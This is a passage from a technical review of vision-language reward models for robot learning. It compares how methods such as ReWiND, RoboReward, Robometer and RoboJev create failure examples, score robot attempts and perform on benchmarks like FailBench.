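Gumbsch and colleagues changed the question instead. Their method, Demo2Reward, starts with a few successful robot demonstrations and cuts each one off at every possible point. The shortened clips provide examples of unfinished attempts without any need to record failures. A second vision-language model then rewrites the task instruction repeatedly, keeping a new version only if it improves

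$$\text{TNR} + 0.01 \times \text{TPR}$$

TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the reward model correctly rejects, and TPR is the share of finished clips that it accepts. The small weight on TPR gives priority to avoiding false positives. The rewritten instructions specify details such as the colour of the nut or the exact position of a mug under a coffee machine.

On a can-moving task, the model accepted every finished clip when given the original instruction, but also 26.1% of the unfinished ones. With the rewritten instruction, it accepted 68.8% of the finished clips and none of the unfinished ones. If these rates held for a robot that succeeded in 5% of its attempts, only 17% of the attempts accepted under the original instruction would be real successes, compared with all of those accepted under the rewritten one.

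The actual false-positive rate during training is probably above zero, because three demonstrations can't show every way to fail. For example, cutting a successful clip short never produces a clip of a dropped can or a can in the wrong bin. Even so, the stricter instruction helped robots learn. When a real arm had to put a lid on a pot, its success rate after about 100 attempts was 20% higher with the stricter instruction than with the original, and about the same as with a hand-written success test.

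## Vision-language reward models trained on robot successes and failures

Demo2Reward needs a few demonstrations to find a strict enough instruction for each new task. The general-purpose reward models of 2026 try to avoid task-specific work by training once on attempts by many different robots. They take a video and a sentence such as "put the bowl on the table" and output a progress score or a probability of success. Concept2Robot used a 174-way classifier for the same job. The newer models accept any sentence, including object names, and learn from failures as well as successes.

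### Where the failures come from

Shared robot datasets consist mostly of demonstrations, so failures are scarce in them too. ReWiND, the 2025 method of Zhang and colleagues, makes failures by playing successful videos backwards. Its network estimates progress after every frame, and the correct answer for frame $t$ of a $T$-frame demonstration is $t/T$. During training, the video sometimes stops at a frame $i$ and runs in reverse for $k$ frames. The correct answers then go back down:

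$$p_{i+s} = \frac{i-s}{T}, \qquad s = 1, \dots, k$$

If a ten-frame video of a robot picking up a cup plays to frame 6 and then runs backward for three frames, the correct outputs rise from 0.1 to 0.6 and then fall to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The edited video looks like a robot grasping the cup and then dropping it. If a video is paired with the instruction for a different task, the correct output is 0 for every frame.

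*RoboReward* creates examples of partial success and failure by keeping a video and changing its instruction. For example, one video shows a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove. If the instruction is changed to "place pepper in the shelf", the video shows partial success, since the robot did move the pepper. If it is changed to "clean the pot on the stove", the video shows no success. One model describes the video, a language model proposes new instructions, and a final check removes examples whose score doesn't fit. *RoboReward* also creates near-misses by cutting successful videos short and keeping the original instruction.

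Each example has a score from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means nothing relevant to the goal changed, 3 means the robot made good progress but left a major requirement unmet, 4 means it missed one minor requirement, and 5 means it met every requirement. The training set has 45,072 examples. Of these, 7,337 come from RoboArena, a collection of real policy tests that people scored for progress, so its failures occurred naturally.

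The team tested what the artificial failures contributed by retraining its smaller, 4-billion-parameter model without some or all of them. The average distance between the predicted and correct scores was 0.845 with all the data, 1.075 without the shortened videos, and 1.450 without any artificial failures. On the RoboArena part of the test, it stayed close to 0.80 in all three cases. Artificial failures evidently help a model with other artificial failures and with robots that RoboArena doesn't cover, but they made no measurable difference for natural failures on RoboArena's own robot.

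For *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,059,370 trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, with some human video. About 140,000 come from datasets that mix good and bad attempts, and roughly three-quarters of those are simulated. They also used rewound videos and mismatched instructions.

### Learning from attempts that have no progress label

A failed attempt is hard to score frame by frame. If a robot carries a cup halfway to the shelf, drops it and picks it up again, its progress at each moment is debatable. It is much easier to say that this attempt was worse than one that ended with the cup on the shelf, and Robometer learns from such comparisons.

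The model builds on Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model. During training it receives one instruction and two videos of eight frames each. It estimates progress and success after every frame of the first video, and outputs a logit $s$ for whether the first video is the better attempt. The loss for the comparison is

$$L_{\text{pref}} = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma(s) & \text{if the first is better} \\ -\log\,(1-\sigma(s)) & \text{if the second is better} \end{cases}$$

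where $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns the logit into a probability. If $s$ is 1, the model gives the first video a 73% chance of being better. The loss is 0.31 if that is right and 1.31 if it is wrong. When a robot uses the reward, it needs only its own video, because the comparison serves to train the model.

Liang and colleagues tested how well reward models rank failed, mediocre and successful attempts on robot set-ups outside the training data. The score is the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked incorrectly. Training on progress alone gave 0.31. Adding comparisons without any real failures raised the score to 0.54, and adding the failures raised it to 0.64. If there are no ties, 0.64 means that 82% of pairs are ranked correctly. RoboReward's 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.50, and Robometer scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data. Robometer's method and its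 larger dataset therefore both seem to help.

*RoboReward* gives a different reason to predict more than success. It compares three rewards trained on simulated tasks: a yes-or-no answer, a continuous progress value and a five-level progress score. Robots learned almost as quickly from either progress reward as from the simulator's true reward, but clearly more slowly from the learned yes-or-no answer. A wrong "yes" leaves the robot without a useful reward signal for that attempt, while a progress score of 4 instead of 3 is a small error.

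### A direct test against rewards learned from people

Zhang and colleagues compared ReWiND with RoboCLIP and the original version of LIV, which was trained on kitchen videos of people. They tested all three on 17 Meta-World tasks that ReWiND had not been trained on. The first column of numbers is the rank correlation between the reward and time in successful videos. The second shows how well the reward ranked failures, near-successes and successes at the same task. Both would be 1 for a perfect reward and about 0 for an uninformative one.

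| Reward | Training video | Progress | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCLIP | people | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| LIV | people | −0.04 | −0.32 |
| LIV, fine-tuned | people, then 100 simulator demonstrations | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| ReWiND | Open X-Embodiment robots | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| ReWiND | 100 simulator demonstrations | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| ReWiND | both | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Neither of the rewards trained only on videos of people distinguished good attempts from bad ones. The progress column is a little unfair to RoboCLIP, which scores whole attempts rather than single moments, but the ranking column measures exactly what a reward needs to do.

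In the fourth row, ReWiND was trained on video of many robots but none from the simulator. It tracked successful demonstrations well but ranked attempts poorly. Most of ReWiND's advantage over RoboCLIP at spotting failures therefore came from 100 demonstrations in the same scene, which RoboCLIP didn't have. DVD and Video-Language Critic also depended on local robot video.

Zhang and colleagues left RoboCLIP out of the policy-learning tests. ReWiND succeeded 79% of the time on eight new simulated tasks, about twice the rate of Video-Language Critic. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice raised its average success rate across five tasks from 12% to 68%. A person also told the robot when it had succeeded, so the reward didn't have to detect success on its own.

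### Robots that learned from the newer models

*RoboReward* uses a model instead of a person to score a robot's attempts. It improves an existing policy on a real arm using only a score at the end of each attempt, and compares its 8-billion-parameter model with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and a human judge. Neither task was in the training data. Each figure is the success rate over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Put toy monkey on towel | Open drawer |
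|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human judge | 75% | 90% |

The robot learned best from the human judge, who gave only a yes or no. This suggests that a simple reward signal works well as long as it is accurate.

Robometer did better than RoboReward's smaller model when Liang and colleagues tested both on another arm. The robot had to move a bowl from a dish rack to the table, and the reward model's output also determined when to end an attempt as successful. Success rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer in about 45 minutes, and to 55% with RoboReward. In a two-part task, putting corn in a pot and then putting the lid on, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%.

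The counts in the appendix to *Robometer* explain the difference. During practice, RoboReward reported success 51 times and was right 6 times, while Robometer reported it 18 times and was right every time. RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot moved the wrong object, and it counted corn that had landed beside the pot as a success. It also wasn't trained to judge attempts in progress, because its training examples are complete clips with one score. Querying the model throughout an attempt gives it many chances to report success too early.

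Robometer was perfect on the bowl but not in every scene. In the drawer experiment described earlier, it rewarded a robot for opening the wrong drawer.

Liang and colleagues also used Robometer in a planner much like DVD's. A model called DreamZero generated several possible futures, each with 1.6 seconds of video and the matching arm movements, and Robometer ranked them. This raised DreamZero's success rate in a cluttered scene from 20% to 70%. Among the experiments with the newer models, this one is most similar to those with class scores and discriminators, so a discriminator would have been a natural comparison.

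### How often the models misjudge an attempt

*RoboReward* tested 22 models on its own benchmark of 2,831 human-checked examples. Its 8B model had the lowest average error, 0.665 on the five-point scale, just below GPT-5 mini's 0.691. The larger GPT-5 had an error of 0.811, and Qwen3-VL 8B, the base model for RoboReward 8B, had 0.892.

Much of the improvement from training is on artificial failures. Training lowered Qwen3-VL 8B's error by 0.234 on Open X-Embodiment, where the failures come from changed instructions and shortened videos, but by only 0.079 on RoboArena's natural attempts. Error also varies widely between robots and cameras. GPT-5's error was 0.283 on one dataset and 1.366 on another, and RoboReward 8B's was 1.394 on videos of a two-armed robot, more than twice its average.

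*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested such models on outside data. It ran 13 models on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, keeping the original success labels. Three-quarters of the failures happened naturally. The table shows balanced accuracy, for which guessing would give 0.50.

| Model | All sources | RoboReward's own data | Contact-rich assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
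| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

The best model misclassified about one in four attempts. If it were equally accurate on successes and failures, and a robot succeeded in 5% of its attempts, only 15% of the attempts the model labeled as successes would be real successes.

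All five models that other groups had trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than the general models they started from. RoboReward did worse than general models even on the 69 clips from its own dataset. In one source that contained only failures, it rejected none of the 30 attempts. On other sources, it made many of the same mistakes as a model that answers "failure" almost every time, so it must also have rejected many successes. A robot that learned from RoboReward would get different kinds of reward errors in different scenes.

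Success is hardest to judge when it depends on contact. A model can detect that a robot moved the wrong object, but the evidence that a peg is fully seated takes up only a few dozen pixels. Navasardyan and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash first find the region that shows the outcome and then judge a cropped video, and its average score rose by 2.3 percentage points. More reasoning didn't help, since the wrong answers they examined tended to come with longer reasoning than the right ones.

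The 13 models did not include Robometer or the strongest general models of late 2026. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) included some of those general models. RoboJev itself is a 27-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 52,598 attempts. It takes ten frames from the main camera and the last frame from any others, and outputs the probability of "true" against "false". Fine-tuning raised its balanced accuracy from 88.1% to 95.2% on a kind of robot arm it had trained on. On laboratories and robots it hadn't trained on, it scored 78.2%, compared with 79.4% for the original model.

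This agrees with FailBench, where specialized training also failed to generalize. It suggests that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model what success looks like on particular robots, which is still useful to people who have those robots.

GPT-6 Astra, with only four frames per attempt, reached 93.3% on the familiar arm, and RoboJev's lead over it could be chance. On 80 attempts at two tasks that RoboJev hadn't trained on, GPT-6 Astra led 96.3% to 92.5%. Chen also tested RoboJev on public videos uploaded by hobbyists and researchers. It was right on 126 of 135, but a person had already excluded another 65 because the outcome wasn't clear. A robot that practises alone will also produce unclear outcomes, and its reward model has to score them.

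One of Chen's smaller tests supports scoring sequences of frames, as DVD does. When RoboJev was given only the final frame, its chance of scoring a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure dropped from 89% to 78% on the unfamiliar robots.

### What human video still contributes

RoboReward's fine-tuning data contain no videos of people doing everyday activities, and neither do ReWiND's. Robometer's collection includes 37,030 human clips from Epic-Kitchens, which make up 3.5% of the total. Another 3.4% comes from datasets that pair human and robot videos, so people appear in at most about 7% of the collection.

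Liang and colleagues used the kitchen clips only for comparisons, because the clips' descriptions and end times were too unreliable for progress labels. In early experiments, training on Epic-Kitchens alone helped the model predict rewards for robots, but training on EgoDex, another collection of first-person human video, did not. The appendix to *Robometer* suggests that Epic-Kitchens helped because its kitchens were cluttered and varied. Nobody reports training Robometer on all its data except the human clips, so how much those clips contribute to the finished model is unknown. Their contribution may well be small, given that adding human clips to plentiful robot video barely helped TimeRewarder.

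Human video may matter more before robot training than during it. Qwen3-VL learned from a broad mix of images, text and video, which presumably included many people. When Liang and colleagues replaced Qwen3-VL in Robometer with a smaller network on top of fixed image and text encoders, the ranking score on unfamiliar robots fell from 0.64 to 0.01. Robometer clearly needs general pretraining, but this comparison doesn't show how much the video of people contributed.

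Researchers who build the newer models tend to treat action classifiers and discriminators as part of the field's history. *RoboReward* lists Concept2Robot and DVD among "early works" that learned rewards from human video, and says that learned rewards have typically served one robot set-up at a time. The two families also differ in their output, which is how the survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* sorts reward models. A class score and a same-task score indicate which task the video resembles, while RoboReward and Robometer estimate how much of the task the robot completed.

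### The two families side by side

Researchers have made few direct comparisons between these families. Of the rewards learned from human activity video, these studies compare only RoboCLIP and LIV with a newer model, and none includes the class score or DVD.

| | Rewards from human action video | Vision-language reward models | Measured together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task range | 174 fixed labels, or tasks close to them | any instruction, with uneven accuracy | no |
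| Robot data | none for the class score; 20 clips per task were enough for DVD | 45,000 to a million examples, but none for a new task | no |
| Speed | no separate timing for the scoring | 0.26 seconds per attempt for RoboJev | no |
| Telling failures from successes | 0.00 ranking score for RoboCLIP | 0.82 for ReWiND, with simulator demonstrations | yes |

The newer models' advantage in the first row is smaller than it looks, because they accept far more instructions but have been used to train robots on far fewer tasks. Shao and colleagues trained policies on 78 simulated tasks with the class score. The *RoboReward* team trained real robots on two tasks with its finished model. Liang and colleagues did so on six tasks with Robometer, though for two of them it only selected the training data.

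A laboratory can download Robometer and use it on a new task without recording anything, because others have already collected the million trajectories. If it uses DVD instead, it has to record its own clips, though only a few.

The older family is likely to have an advantage in speed, at least for planning. RoboJev takes 0.26 seconds to score a video on one high-end graphics processor, which is negligible after a real attempt that lasts a minute. But a planner that scored 100 imagined videos one after another would need 26 seconds for each decision. Scoring them in batches or using a smaller model would be faster. The class score and DVD use a small convolutional network that should take a fraction of the time.

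The missing figure for failure detection would be easy to get, because FailBench's clips and labels are public and many of its instructions are for picking, placing and pushing, which Something-Something's labels also cover. Running the 174-way classifier on those clips would show how far its class score falls below the best vision-language model's 0.77, and whether it beats chance.
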